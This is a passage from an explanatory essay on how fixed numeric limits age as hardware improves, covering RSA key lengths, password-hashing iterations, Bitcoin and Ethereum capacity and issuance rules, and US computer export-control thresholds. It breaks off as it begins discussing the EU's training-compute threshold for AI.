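The factoring record also depends on who tries to break it. It stood at 829 bits for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number on September 3, 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On September 19 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number with the company's model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that AI agents had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the work was done on idle machines. The 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as the 829-bit one. GPUs had been improving for years, but the public record did not reflect this until someone adapted the software.

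A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. If the combined 18-month doubling continued, the public record would reach it in about seven more years. Weis thinks many organisations with large GPU fleets could already break such keys. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers and cut the cost of forging signatures. Keys of 2,048 bits are still well out of reach, since breaking one would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record. Closing that gap would take about 53 years at the pace of the public record, or 24 at the pace Lenstra and Verheul assumed.

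Official minimum key lengths are close to the 2001 forecast for RSA but not for symmetric keys. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) compares the main official minimums.

| Source | Minimum RSA key | Minimum symmetric key |
|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and Verheul, for 2026 | 2,236 bits | 90 bits |
| NIST, US standards institute, to 2030 | 2,048 bits | 112 bits |
| ANSSI, French cybersecurity agency, to 2030 | 2,048 bits | 128 bits |
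| BSI, German cybersecurity agency, to 2026 | 3,000 bits | 128 bits |
| NSA, US National Security Agency | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |

Agencies can build a large safety margin into symmetric keys because, as Lenstra notes, longer keys barely slow the system down. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that tripling the length of an RSA key makes decryption 27 times slower, so a planner using RSA has more reason to look for the shortest safe key.

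The close match for RSA is partly luck. Lenstra and Verheul overestimated how quickly attackers would improve, at least judging by publicly known attacks, and they left out quantum computers. Large enough quantum computers, if engineers can build them, could factor RSA keys of any practical length, and that threat now determines when RSA will be retired. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an online tracker, gives NIST's dates as 2030 for deprecating RSA and 2035 for disallowing it.

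### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so nobody could have predicted them from chip prices. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

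Lenstra had explained in 2004 why this risk is so hard to forecast. Moore's law may partly fulfil itself, because the chip industry works to keep to it, but nothing similar controls the pace of code-breaking. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that past progress in factoring would continue smoothly. They warned that "a single bright idea" could overturn this assumption, as had happened in the 1980s with the popular knapsack cryptosystems.

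Longer keys can compensate for some discoveries. If a new method cut the computation needed for factoring by a factor of a million, the formula would give about 3,200 bits in 2026 instead of 2,236. But a discovery can change how the work of breaking a key grows with its length, and then a system may need impractically long keys or have no safe length. The two companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders cannot calculate a new length.

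The practical defence is to be able to replace the algorithm quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several more years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies supported the US government's call for everyone to make the same move as soon as possible.

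The replacements could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production system, but an organisation that can switch algorithms only once may be unable to replace the new one if it fails.

Switching also does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. An organisation can stop using a weak signature scheme tomorrow, but it cannot re-encrypt a file that someone else holds. For secrets that must last decades, planners should therefore choose a key length and algorithm for the whole period at the outset, and also restrict access to the encrypted data. Lenstra wrote that even then, nobody can fully guarantee long-term protection.

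### Password hashing and repeated review

Websites that store passwords can keep increasing the work an attacker must do. A careful site stores the output of a slow function instead of the password itself. One common function, PBKDF2, repeats a short calculation for a set number of iterations. Someone who steals the stored outputs has to run every iteration for each guess, while the site runs them once per login.

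The standard that introduced PBKDF2 in 2000 recommended at least 1,000 iterations. By 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommended 600,000 for a common version of the function. That is 9.2 doublings in 23 years, or one every 2.5 years. Experts chose new numbers from time to time based on the available hardware rather than following a preset rate, and the resulting doubling time closely matches the 2.46 years that GPU price-performance took to double between 2006 and 2021.

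A preset schedule that doubled the iteration count every 18 months, following one version of Moore's law, would have reached 41 million by 2023. If 600,000 iterations take a site's server 0.2 seconds, 41 million would take about 14 seconds per login. Leaving the count at 1,000 would have kept logins fast, but each guess would have taken only 1/600 of the computation needed under the 2023 recommendation of 600,000.

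The iteration count cannot keep doubling every 2.5 years forever, even under a well-run review, because logins would become too slow. A thief can test many password guesses at once, so the cost of an attack depends on parallel throughput per dollar. A login has to run its iterations in order, so its delay depends on single-task speed, which has doubled only about every 4.4 years since 2005. At these rates, the login delay would double roughly every six years, growing from 0.2 seconds to about two seconds after 20 years.

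Newer functions such as Argon2 also require a set amount of memory for each guess, which limits how many guesses a chip can test at once. Since 2011, the price of memory has fallen much more slowly than the price of arithmetic, so a memory requirement should weaken more slowly than an iteration count.

A new recommendation protects only the sites that adopt it. A site can rehash a stored password with more iterations the next time the user logs in, because it briefly has the password itself. If the user never returns, the account keeps the old iteration count unless the site adds another layer of hashing or resets the password. Hashes that a thief has already copied keep the old count permanently.

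## Setting issuance and capacity rules for digital currencies

A currency whose coins are made by computing needs to raise the work required for each coin as computers improve, much as a website can raise its iteration count. Otherwise, coins get cheaper to make every year.

The cryptographer Adam Back ran into this problem with hashcash, which he proposed in 1997 as a defence against junk email. The sender attaches a stamp that takes some computing to make. The sender's computer tries one number after another, combines each with details of the email, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. A number is a valid stamp if the string starts with, say, 20 zeros. Finding one takes about a million (2^20) tries on average, but the recipient can check it with a single calculation.

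If price-performance doubles every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as many 20-zero hashcash stamps after ten years. Email is little affected, because recipients can ask for one more zero at each doubling. But anyone who saved old stamps as money would see them lose value as new ones got cheaper. Back wrote to the Cypherpunks mailing list in September 1999, "Hashcash inflates because processors get faster." In a reply quoting this remark, Stewart (1999) suggested that such a coin might suit people who sell computing services, because their costs fall at about the same rate as the coin's value, though he thought it would be "pretty tough" to keep the two in line.

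### Two ways to create b-money

Back was contrasting hashcash with b-money, a currency that Wei Dai had proposed in 1998. Under Dai's proposal, anyone can create money by solving a computational problem whose solution has no other use. The solver's reward depends on the cost of the computing, measured against a standard basket of commodities. If a problem takes 100 hours on the most economical computer for the job, and those hours cost as much as three baskets, everyone credits the solver with three units. If a new computer halves the time at the same hourly price, the same problem earns only 1.5 units, so faster hardware does not make money cheaper to create.

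An anonymous message to the list (1999) describes how this rule would affect prices. Suppose that 100 hours of computing cost one unit of b-money and a basket costs 0.33 units. A solver spends one unit and receives three, so people keep creating money until the extra supply triples all prices. A basket then costs one unit, and creating money is no longer profitable. If better technology later makes the basket cheaper, creating money becomes profitable again until the price returns to one unit. But if people lose interest in the currency and a basket rises to two units, nobody creates more money, and the rule cannot bring the price back down because it has no way to withdraw existing money.

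In 1998, Back objected that a student with access to a campus full of workstations could compute for free. Dai replied in *Re: Wei Dei's "b-money" protocol* that a problem people can solve for free would by definition earn nothing. B-money would therefore need problems that idle computers on a slow network cannot easily share, and he was not sure that any existed.

The basket rule also requires the account keepers to know the current cost of computing. Dai thought this might be impossible, because computing technology advances "rapidly and not always publicly". If price-performance grows by 41 percent a year and the keepers' figures are always a year old, computing that costs one basket earns 1.41 units, and the price of a basket settles at 1.41 units instead of one. That error is constant, but a secret tenfold improvement would do more damage, because its owner could spend one basket on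 computing, receive ten units, and keep profiting until prices had risen tenfold.

Dai therefore proposed an alternative that fixes the amount of money created instead of its cost. In each period, the account keepers decide how much b-money to create. Bidders state how much they want and which problem they will solve in return, and the keepers accept the bids that offer the most computation per unit. Suppose the keepers decide to create 1,000 units and the winners offer an hour of computing for each. If everyone's computers become twice as fast, competition doubles the computation offered per unit, but the keepers still create only 1,000 units. The owner of a secret machine could win more of the auction but could not increase the total created. The keepers no longer need to know what computing costs, but they must agree on how much money the economy needs, which Dai left to calculation and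 negotiation.

### Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment

Bitcoin also fixes the quantity of new money, but it leaves no room for negotiation. Its pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, presented it on a cryptography mailing list in 2008. Another member, Ray Dillinger, objected that the currency would inflate by about 35 percent a year because computers got that much faster. The objection would have been valid if the work per coin had been fixed. At that rate, the same spending on machines would produce 20 times as many coins a year after a decade. Nakamoto replied in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* that the work per coin would rise with the network's computing power, so everyone would know in advance how many coins would be created each year.

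The mechanism works as follows:

1. Computers called miners gather new transactions into a block and search for a number that brings the block's hash below a target. This is the same kind of search as in hashcash, but the target can change by much finer steps than a whole zero.
2. The first miner to succeed adds the block to the shared record and receives new coins. The reward has been 3.125 bitcoins since April 2024.
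3. After every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time they took with the 14 days they should have taken at ten minutes each, as *PROOF OF VALUE ALIENATION (PoVA)* (2019) describes.
4. The software then resets the difficulty, which is proportional to the average number of tries a block needs:

new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 days ÷ actual time

A single adjustment can change the difficulty by at most a factor of four in either direction. The table shows what happens if every miner's hardware doubles in speed at the start of a 2,016-block period.

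| | Before | First 7 days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries per second (before = 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty (before = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minutes per block | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| New bitcoins per day | 450 | 900 | 450 |

The 2,016 blocks take seven days instead of 14, so the difficulty doubles and issuance returns to 450 coins a day. Issuance ends up one week, or 3,150 coins, ahead of schedule, and the lead stops growing.

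If computing power grows steadily, the difficulty always lags slightly behind it. Growth of 41 percent a year is 1.3 percent every two weeks, so blocks arrive about every 9.9 minutes and issuance runs 1.3 percent too fast. The eventual total is still 21 million coins, because the reward halves after every 210,000 blocks regardless of the date.

Bitcoin's own history is a much harder test, because by April 2024 the difficulty was about 86 trillion times its starting value. At ten minutes each, the first 840,000 blocks should have taken almost exactly 16 years, but they took about eight months less. No forecast made in 2009 could have kept issuance that close to plan. The difficulty adjustment did so because it responds to the rate at which blocks arrive, whether better chips, a higher coin price or a power cut changed that rate.

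The rule does not make the network cheaper to run as hardware improves, because miners add machines as long as the new coins are worth more than the cost of winning them. If a day's coins are worth $30 million, miners will spend close to $30 million a day to win them, and chips that are twice as efficient let them make twice as many tries for the same money. More efficient equipment "only raises the network difficulty" (Swanson 2014, *Bitcoins*). The electricity that miners use therefore depends more on the price of the coin than on the quality of their chips, which is why *Taxing Bitcoin* (2022) studies a tax on that price as a way to reduce electricity use.

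The rule also does not stabilise the coin's value. Nakamoto accepted that prices would be steady only if the number of users happened to grow as fast as the supply. Because supply cannot respond to demand, the price has to absorb every change in demand. In November 2014, Buterin noted in *The Search for a Stable Cryptocurrency* (2014) that people who held bitcoins had lost about 67 percent of their wealth in eleven months.

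### Inferring the coin's price from difficulty

One way to steady the price would be to issue more coins when it rises and fewer when it falls. The software would then need to know the price, and a currency designed to avoid trusted institutions cannot simply ask an exchange for it. Difficulty is a tempting substitute, because the network already records it and it is expensive to manipulate. Competition between miners links the two roughly as follows:

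coin price × coins per block ≈ tries per block × cost per try

The software can determine the number of coins and tries per block but not the cost per try, which falls as mining hardware improves. To work out the coin's price, the designer has to assume how fast that cost falls. As with a preset schedule, an error in the assumed rate compounds.

Suppose the designer follows Moore's law and assumes that the number of tries a dollar buys grows by 41 percent a year, but it grows by only 20 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the estimated price to the true price is (1.20 ÷ 1.41)^10, or about 0.2, so the software estimates that a $1 coin is worth 20 cents. If the rule is meant to keep the price stable at $1, this error alone will make the software hold back coins until the price reaches about $5. If the two rates were swapped, it would issue coins until the price fell to about 20 cents.

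Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote that the cost of computing had been halving every two years, but that the halving time could easily change to 18 months or five years. After ten years, prices under those two rates would differ 25-fold. He tried several ways to separate hardware from price and tested them on Bitcoin's history.

Buterin's "compensated" estimator reduces the estimated price by a fixed percentage each day to allow for better hardware. He chose 0.48 percent because it best fitted the first 780 days of bitcoin prices, then tested it on the next 780. That rate implies that mining hardware became almost six times as cost-effective each year, which was plausible while miners were moving from ordinary processors to GPUs, but not as a permanent rate. Buterin expected the improvement to slow eventually to a doubling every two years. If it had done so while the software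 still used 0.48 percent, the estimated price would have been too low by a factor of four after one year and 17 after two.

His "bounded" estimator lets the rate of hardware improvement vary. It attributes the first 5.88 percent of any two-week increase in difficulty to hardware and the rest to a rise in price. If difficulty rises by 20 percent in two weeks, the estimated price rises by 14.12 percent. Because technology does not get worse, the estimator treats every fall in difficulty as a fall in price. This method should catch sudden bubbles, but it can be wrong about slow changes. Suppose the hardware stays the same while the coin's price rises by 3 percent every two weeks for a year, slightly more than doubling, and then drops back to its starting level. The estimator misses the whole rise but records the whole fall, so its final estimate is less than half the true price.

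Buterin judged from his charts that such estimators could remove at least half of a cryptocurrency's volatility, and perhaps two-thirds once mining had matured. But each half of his data covers only about two years, so the test provides little evidence about an error that compounds over ten. He also warned of a feedback loop. If the rule pays miners more coins per block when the estimated price rises, more miners join and difficulty rises again, which looks like another price increase unless the software corrects for the larger reward. He suggested avoiding this by estimating the price from one market and issuing coins through another. Ethereum's developers adopted none of this for its own currency because they wanted to keep it simple.

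In *How to Make a Digital Currency on a Blockchain Stable*, Saito and Iwamura (2018) instead use the time between blocks as their signal. They limit how far the difficulty can readjust, so that blocks arrive faster when miners rush in, and they change the mining reward when the interval moves beyond a threshold. They can also shrink the supply, which b-money could not do, by charging negative interest on old coins. Their simple simulations cover rises and falls in demand. But a new generation of mining chips also makes blocks arrive faster, and the interval alone is not enough to distinguish better chips from higher demand.

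### Coins that cost a fixed amount of computation

A simpler group of proposals makes no estimate of the price. Jutla (2021), in *Inflation-Tracking Proof-of-Work Crypto-Currencies*, proposed increasing the mining reward in proportion to difficulty, and argued that the coin's price would then follow the inflation of ordinary currencies over the medium to long term. If the reward is k coins per try, the number of tries cancels out of the miners' equation, leaving:

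coin price ≈ cost per try ÷ k

The rule is attractive because demand no longer appears in the equation. When more people want the coin, miners make more of it until the price returns to the cost of production. But the price now follows the cost of computing. If that cost halves every two years, the coin loses 29 percent of its value a year and is worth 1/32 of its original value after ten years. Dillinger had warned Nakamoto about this inflation, and the difficulty adjustment no longer prevents it.

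The coin can follow the general price level only if the cost per try does too, or if k shrinks at the right rate to make up the difference. Jutla recommends reducing the mining reward over time to attract early interest in the currency. This would also counter the effect of cheaper hardware, but to cancel that effect the designer would have to forecast how fast hardware improves.

Designers of similar coins have handled this in different ways. *Cryptocurrencies without Proof of Work* (2014) fixes the cost of a coin by removing the difficulty adjustment, and acknowledges that the fixed work may become easier for future hardware. Shyshatsky, Manoharan and colleagues (2020), in *JaxNet*, also make the reward proportional to difficulty, but they let the coin's exchange rate float with supply and demand rather than aim for a stable price. They also list four electricity-pegged coins proposed on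 a Bitcoin forum between 2011 and 2014, none of which was finished, as far as they know.

*Elasticoin* ties the cost of a coin to the time a processor spends on a calculation whose steps must be done in order. A faster processor completes more steps in that time but earns no extra coins, so gains in speed alone do not increase issuance. The price of running a processor for a day can still fall, and the cost of a coin would fall with it. The coin's designer concedes that it might inflate "quite a bit more" than the dollar over a long period, but argues that people could still use it for payments because its value would swing less than bitcoin's.

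At least one coin of this type is in use. In *$QI Activation*, Veronika (2025) announced the launch of Qi, which Quai Network's *The Qi Token* calls an "energy dollar". Its mining reward is proportional to the number of tries a block is expected to need. Quai Network says each unit represents a roughly constant amount of energy, but that is true only while the energy per try stays the same. If mining chips became 20 percent more efficient each year and nobody corrected the formula, a new coin would represent 17 percent less energy each year, and about a sixth of the original amount after ten years.

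### Bitcoin's block-size limit

Bitcoin's rule for issuing coins needed no hardware forecast, but its capacity rule set a fixed limit of 1,000,000 bytes (1 MB) of transactions per block. Every full node (a computer that checks the whole record for itself) has to download, check and usually store each block. A higher limit allows more payments but makes nodes more expensive to run, and if only large companies can afford to run them, everyone else has to trust those companies.

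By 2014 the number of transactions was approaching the limit, and developers began to argue about how to raise it. Gavin Andresen, one of the project's leading developers, wanted a limit that followed Moore's law, and in a mailing-list message of October 2014 he suggested raising it by 40 percent a year for 20 years. Somebody had pointed out that processor clock speeds had stopped rising. Andresen replied that the number of cores on a chip was still growing, "so Moore's Law continues", and that Bitcoin's software already used all the cores to check transactions.

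Two Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs) followed in the summer of 2015. BIP 101, *Increase maximum block size* (Andresen, 2015), would have raised the limit to 8 MB in January 2016 and doubled it every two years until 2036, with straight-line growth between doublings. BIP 103, *Block size following technological growth* (Wuille, 2015), would have raised the limit by 4.4 percent about every 97 days, or 17.7 percent a year, starting in January 2017.

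BIP 101's formula would set the limit at about 372 MB on December 5, 2026, after five full doublings from 8 MB and 45 percent of the sixth (8 MB × 32 × 1.45). BIP 103's limit would have risen 38 times by then, counting the increase on its first day, to about 5.2 MB (2^(38/16)).

| | BIP 101 | BIP 103 |
|---|---|---|
| First new limit | 8 MB in January 2016 | 1.04 MB in January 2017 |
| Growth per year | 41% | 17.7% |
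| Limit in December 2026 | 372 MB | 5.2 MB |
| Full blocks for a year at that limit | 20 terabytes | 270 gigabytes |
| Limit in late January 2036 | 8,192 MB | 23 MB |
| Final limit | 8,192 MB from 2036 | 2,048 MB from 2063 |

The 72-fold gap in 2026 comes partly from the starting limits, since BIP 101 starts at eight times the old limit and BIP 103 starts close to it. BIP 101's faster growth accounts for the remaining factor of nine and would be the larger part of the gap from then on.

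### The evidence behind the two growth rates

Andresen chose 8 MB after testing the software with larger blocks and hearing from miners with slow connections, especially in China. He based the two-year doubling on long-term trends in processing power, storage and internet bandwidth. He set an end date because exponential growth cannot last forever.

Pieter Wuille, another Bitcoin developer, thought bandwidth was the bottleneck and based his 17.7 percent growth rate on bandwidth's average growth in recent years. Writing as "sipa" in the online discussion of Andresen's proposal, *BIP 101 : maximum block size increase* (2015), he objected that Moore's law "only talks about number of components". He argued that a limit suited to the slowest of the technologies involved should grow by no more than 17 percent a year.

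Wuille's reasoning is sounder, whatever the right figure for bandwidth. A node needs bandwidth, processing power and storage, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another, so a limit based on their average growth rate would outgrow the slowest. If bandwidth grew by 17.7 percent a year, a full block under BIP 101 would load a typical connection eight times as heavily by December 2026 as an 8 MB block did at the start, and 39 times as heavily by 2036. If bandwidth instead kept up with BIP 101, a limit that grew at Wuille's rate would keep out many payments that the network could have handled.

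Many home connections could have received the blocks of 2026, since 372 MB every ten minutes is a steady 5 megabits a second. However, a node also passes blocks on to others, and a miner needs each new block within seconds. Storage would have been harder for an ordinary user. If every block since January 2016 had been full, a node that kept them all would have needed about 54 terabytes. Under BIP 103, full blocks since January 2017 would have come to about 1.3 terabytes.

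Both authors expected someone to step in if the forecast turned out too high, and Bitcoin's design makes that easier than correcting one that is too low. A majority of miners can enforce a smaller limit without everyone else changing their software, because old software still accepts small blocks. A larger limit requires every full node to upgrade, and those that do not may end up on a separate version of the currency. This seems to favour a generous schedule, provided miners would tighten it when needed, but they are not the people most likely to suffer from an excessive limit. Andresen's proposal mentions simulations in which larger blocks gave an advantage to miners with fast connections. If those miners hold a majority, they have little reason to reduce the limit, and the people who run ordinary nodes have no vote on it.

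Andresen also considered limits that respond to events, such as the one in BIP 100, another developer's proposal to let miners vote on the block size limit within bounds. He had offered to help program it and found that a computer might receive a block before the earlier votes needed to calculate the limit. With a preset schedule, the computer needs only the date on the block. Wuille was surprised by this objection because the software could check the size later. A single increase to 2 MB would have been the most conservative option, but Andresen expected the argument to start again once blocks were full.

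Neither schedule took effect. BIP 101 needed support from miners in 750 of 1,000 consecutive blocks and never got it, and both proposals are now marked "Closed". In August 2017 Bitcoin instead adopted an upgrade called Segregated Witness, which counts part of each transaction's data at a quarter of its size, allowing blocks of up to about 4 MB. Supporters of larger blocks split off that month to form Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency with a limit of 8 MB. Bitcoin's maximum in 2026 is close to BIP 103's figure and about a hundredth of BIP 101's. This does not show that Wuille forecast bandwidth correctly, because the limit resulted from a political dispute and nobody has run the network with 372 MB blocks.

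### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum runs programs as well as recording payments, so it limits the work in each block rather than the block's size. Each operation uses a set amount of "gas", based on how much computing or storage it needs. The operators who produce blocks vote the gas limit up or down, but most leave their software on its default setting, so the practical way to change the limit is to change that default.

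In April 2025 the Ethereum researcher Dankrad Feist proposed a default gas limit that would rise automatically. His first version would have raised the limit from 36 million to 3.6 billion in four years, according to The Block's *Ethereum researcher proposes 100-fold 'exponential' gas limit boost to improve mainnet scaling* (2025). In the revised version, Feist (2025), *Exponential Gas Limit Increase*, the limit starts at 50 million around June 2025 and grows tenfold every two years, stopping at 5 billion after four years. Operators could override the default, and the community would decide on a new schedule after that.

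Tenfold growth in two years is a doubling about every seven months, much faster than hardware trends like those behind BIP 101. If hardware doubled every two years, it would provide a factor of four over the four years, and the remaining factor of 25 would have to come from better software and a redesigned network. In the forum thread *Exponential Gas Limit Increase via Default Client Voting Behavior*, one participant explained that hardware might contribute even less, because programs that keep Ethereum's full history update it one step at a time, so more cores do not help. Single-task speed has grown by about 17 percent a year since 2005, which would give less than a twofold gain in four years.

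In *Discussion topic for EIP-7938*, Feist offered the schedule less as a forecast than as a public commitment, which he argued would give application developers something to plan around and make performance work a priority for Ethereum's own programmers. Knowing the goal helps because a database built for a hundred times the present load needs a different design from one built for five times. The chip industry's roadmaps worked similarly, but a chip maker that missed a date released its new chips late. Ethereum's limit would rise even if its programmers missed their date, unless enough operators noticed and overrode it.

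Other participants in the thread objected on this point. One wrote that the network should have a goal but raise the limit only after the software could handle it. The same participant calculated how fast Ethereum's "state", the data about accounts and programs that nodes need at hand, could grow if users spent all their gas on storage. At 3.6 billion gas per block, it could grow by up to 14 terabytes a year, compared with 140 gigabytes at the existing limit. By the same arithmetic, the revised end point of 5 billion would allow about 19 terabytes. Real use would be well below this maximum, though cheap gas would encourage people to store more. Another developer thought a 10- to 20-fold increase was more realistic, and that a hundredfold increase might take six years.

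A smaller flaw in the schedule was that Feist's formula counts epochs, which are groups of 32 block slots, instead of calendar time. Ethereum's developers were already discussing shorter slots. If they had halved the slot time, the limit would have grown tenfold every year instead of every two years, and there would also have been twice as many blocks. Feist agreed that such a change would require a new schedule. BIP 101 avoids this problem because it uses the date on each block.

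Ethereum's developers did not adopt the schedule, and the proposal's status is now "Stagnant". The limit rose in smaller steps instead, from 36 million to 45 million in July 2025 and to 60 million in late November, shortly before the Fusaka upgrade. *Set default gas limit to 60M* (Gold, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2025), which Feist co-wrote with many others, set out the procedure for reaching 60 million: developers would run test networks with every combination of the main programs, fill the blocks with artificial transactions, fix whatever broke and start again. Once everything worked, the limit would go up incrementally. The paper also identified the next obstacle, a separate 10-megabyte limit on messages between nodes, which the largest possible block would reach at around 150 million gas.

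Feist's schedule would have passed 150 million gas in May 2026 and 200 million in August, and reached about 288 million by early December. In October, developers postponed a trial of 200 million on a public test network while they investigated a problem with a related change to gas prices, and they set no date for the main network (Chowdhary 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*). Smith (2026) explains in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027* that new gas prices could break or disrupt thousands of existing programs.

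Faster chips would not have solved the problem that held up the upgrade, which concerned how Ethereum charges old programs. Supporters of the schedule could still argue that a firm commitment might have made the developers work faster. As a compromise, one forum participant suggested publishing a path for the limit but raising it only while measurements such as block processing time stayed within bounds. Application developers could still plan around the path, and the limit would stop rising if the software fell behind.

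## Setting computing thresholds in law

A limit set in law takes longer to change than Ethereum's, which developers can raise by changing a default setting once their tests succeed. Officials have to agree on a number, publish it and sometimes wait for a legislature. The United States went through this repeatedly with its export controls on computers. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, where buyers might use them to design weapons. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design.

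### US export limits from 1996 to 2002

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Tier 3 included China, India, Russia and much of the Middle East. Without an individual licence, civilian buyers in Tier 3 could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers could get computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS.

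Officials chose a limit of 7,000 MTOPS because they expected such computers to be widely available within two years. They also judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. Flamm estimates that the throughput of Intel's desktop processors grew by 62 percent a year in the late 1990s. At that rate, performance would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS in nine months. Once widely available computers reached 10,000 MTOPS, no limit could exempt all of them and still cover every machine with strategic uses.

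The table shows the Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers. From October 2000 it applied to military buyers too, because the Bureau stopped distinguishing between the two. The last column shows what the limit would have been if it had grown by 62 percent a year from the start.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Doubling time since previous step | Limit at 62% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – | 7,000 |
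| August 1999 | 12,300 | 4.3 years | 38,000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 10 months | 51,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 15 months | 68,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 2 months | 78,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months | 133,000 |

From January 1996 to January 2001 the limit doubled every 17 months on average, the same as Flamm's figure for throughput. The match depends on the end date, because up to October 2000 the limit had doubled only every 28 months on average. In August 1999 the new limit was only a third of what chip progress would have implied.

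The limit then tripled in three months, which had little to do with faster chips. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) explained that buyers could get the same performance by linking many personal computers. A limit on each machine does little to stop buyers who can do this.

Intel's new Itanium chip seems to have prompted the next increase (Federal Register, 2002), according to reports relayed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them at 190,000 MTOPS.

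There was also a general control level, below which exporters needed no licence for most destinations. It rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in March 2000, according to the Federal Register (2000). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records a later increase from 28,000 to 190,000 that December, which made it equal to the Tier 3 limit.

If the 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS had stayed in place, it would have covered many ordinary desktop computers by 2004, when new ones were rated at 6,000 to 12,000. Until 2006, one part of the US anti-terrorism controls kept a threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the power of Intel's 386, a chip from the 1980s. This did less harm than it would have done elsewhere, because these controls were meant to keep nearly all computers from a few governments.

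### Reviews and waiting periods

Officials meant the 1996 limits to remain effective for 18 to 24 months, but the Tier 3 limit did not change for three and a half years. Congress tightened the controls with a defence law in November 1997, which required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but the change took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress.

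In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months. The Tier 3 limit next rose in August 1999, then four more times, after gaps of seven, seven, three and 14 months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the Tier 2 limit to 20,000 MTOPS and forecast a further increase, to between 32,000 and 36,000, six months later. In March 2000 officials set it at 33,000. Manufacturers could plan around the forecast, though officials remained free to change it.

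The waiting period made the notification level out of date almost as soon as it took effect. A level of 6,500 MTOPS took effect on January 23, 2000, and nine days later the president announced an increase to 12,500. That level took effect on August 14, eleven days after he had announced the next increase, to 28,000. The 28,000 level took effect on February 26, 2001, and a level of 85,000 replaced it 22 days later (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000, and the following rule).

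If processor speed grows 62 percent a year, processors become 27 percent faster in 180 days and 8 percent faster in 60. In October 2000, Congress cut the wait before a higher limit could take effect from 180 days to 60. Kydland and Prescott argued that a delay can make a rule more credible, but this one applied even when everybody expected the limit to rise.

Congress also got little useful information during the wait. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the administration was basing its decisions on which computers buyers could get elsewhere. The administration had not worked out which military uses mattered at each level of performance, and neither law nor regulation defined "widely available". A longer review would not have helped much without a way to determine the right limit.

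Officials sometimes forgot to update related numbers. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special licensing procedure, which made sense while national security controls began at 260. When that threshold rose to 2,000 in 1998, the exemption stopped having any effect, but officials overlooked it until 2006. A drafter can avoid this by defining a limit once and having every other provision refer to it.

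### Why officials replaced MTOPS

Critics had attacked the unit itself for a decade. A 1995 study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense called MTOPS a poor measure for export controls. Between December 2000 and April 2001, the General Accounting Office, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all recommended dropping MTOPS. President Clinton wanted to end the computer controls altogether because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required them. In 2003, the House of Representatives narrowly voted against repealing that part of the law.

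The unit changed in April 2006, after the countries that coordinate these controls agreed on a new one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave two main reasons. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had become good at in order to handle video and sound, so it could overstate their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of cheap processors from vector computers, which are specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Officials cared more about vector computers because they were better at some important national security work.

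The replacement counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and gives vector processors three times the weight:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × peak rate of vector processors + 0.3 × peak rate of other processors

Officials set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector computer reaches it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. Officials also considered counting processors or measuring the speed of memory and connections, but these were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. The weights are rough averages for the machines of the time, so they can become outdated even if officials keep raising the limit.

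### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

Most AI laws that use a computing threshold apply it to the total computation used to train a model instead of the speed of a machine. For a typical language model, developers estimate the total as follows:

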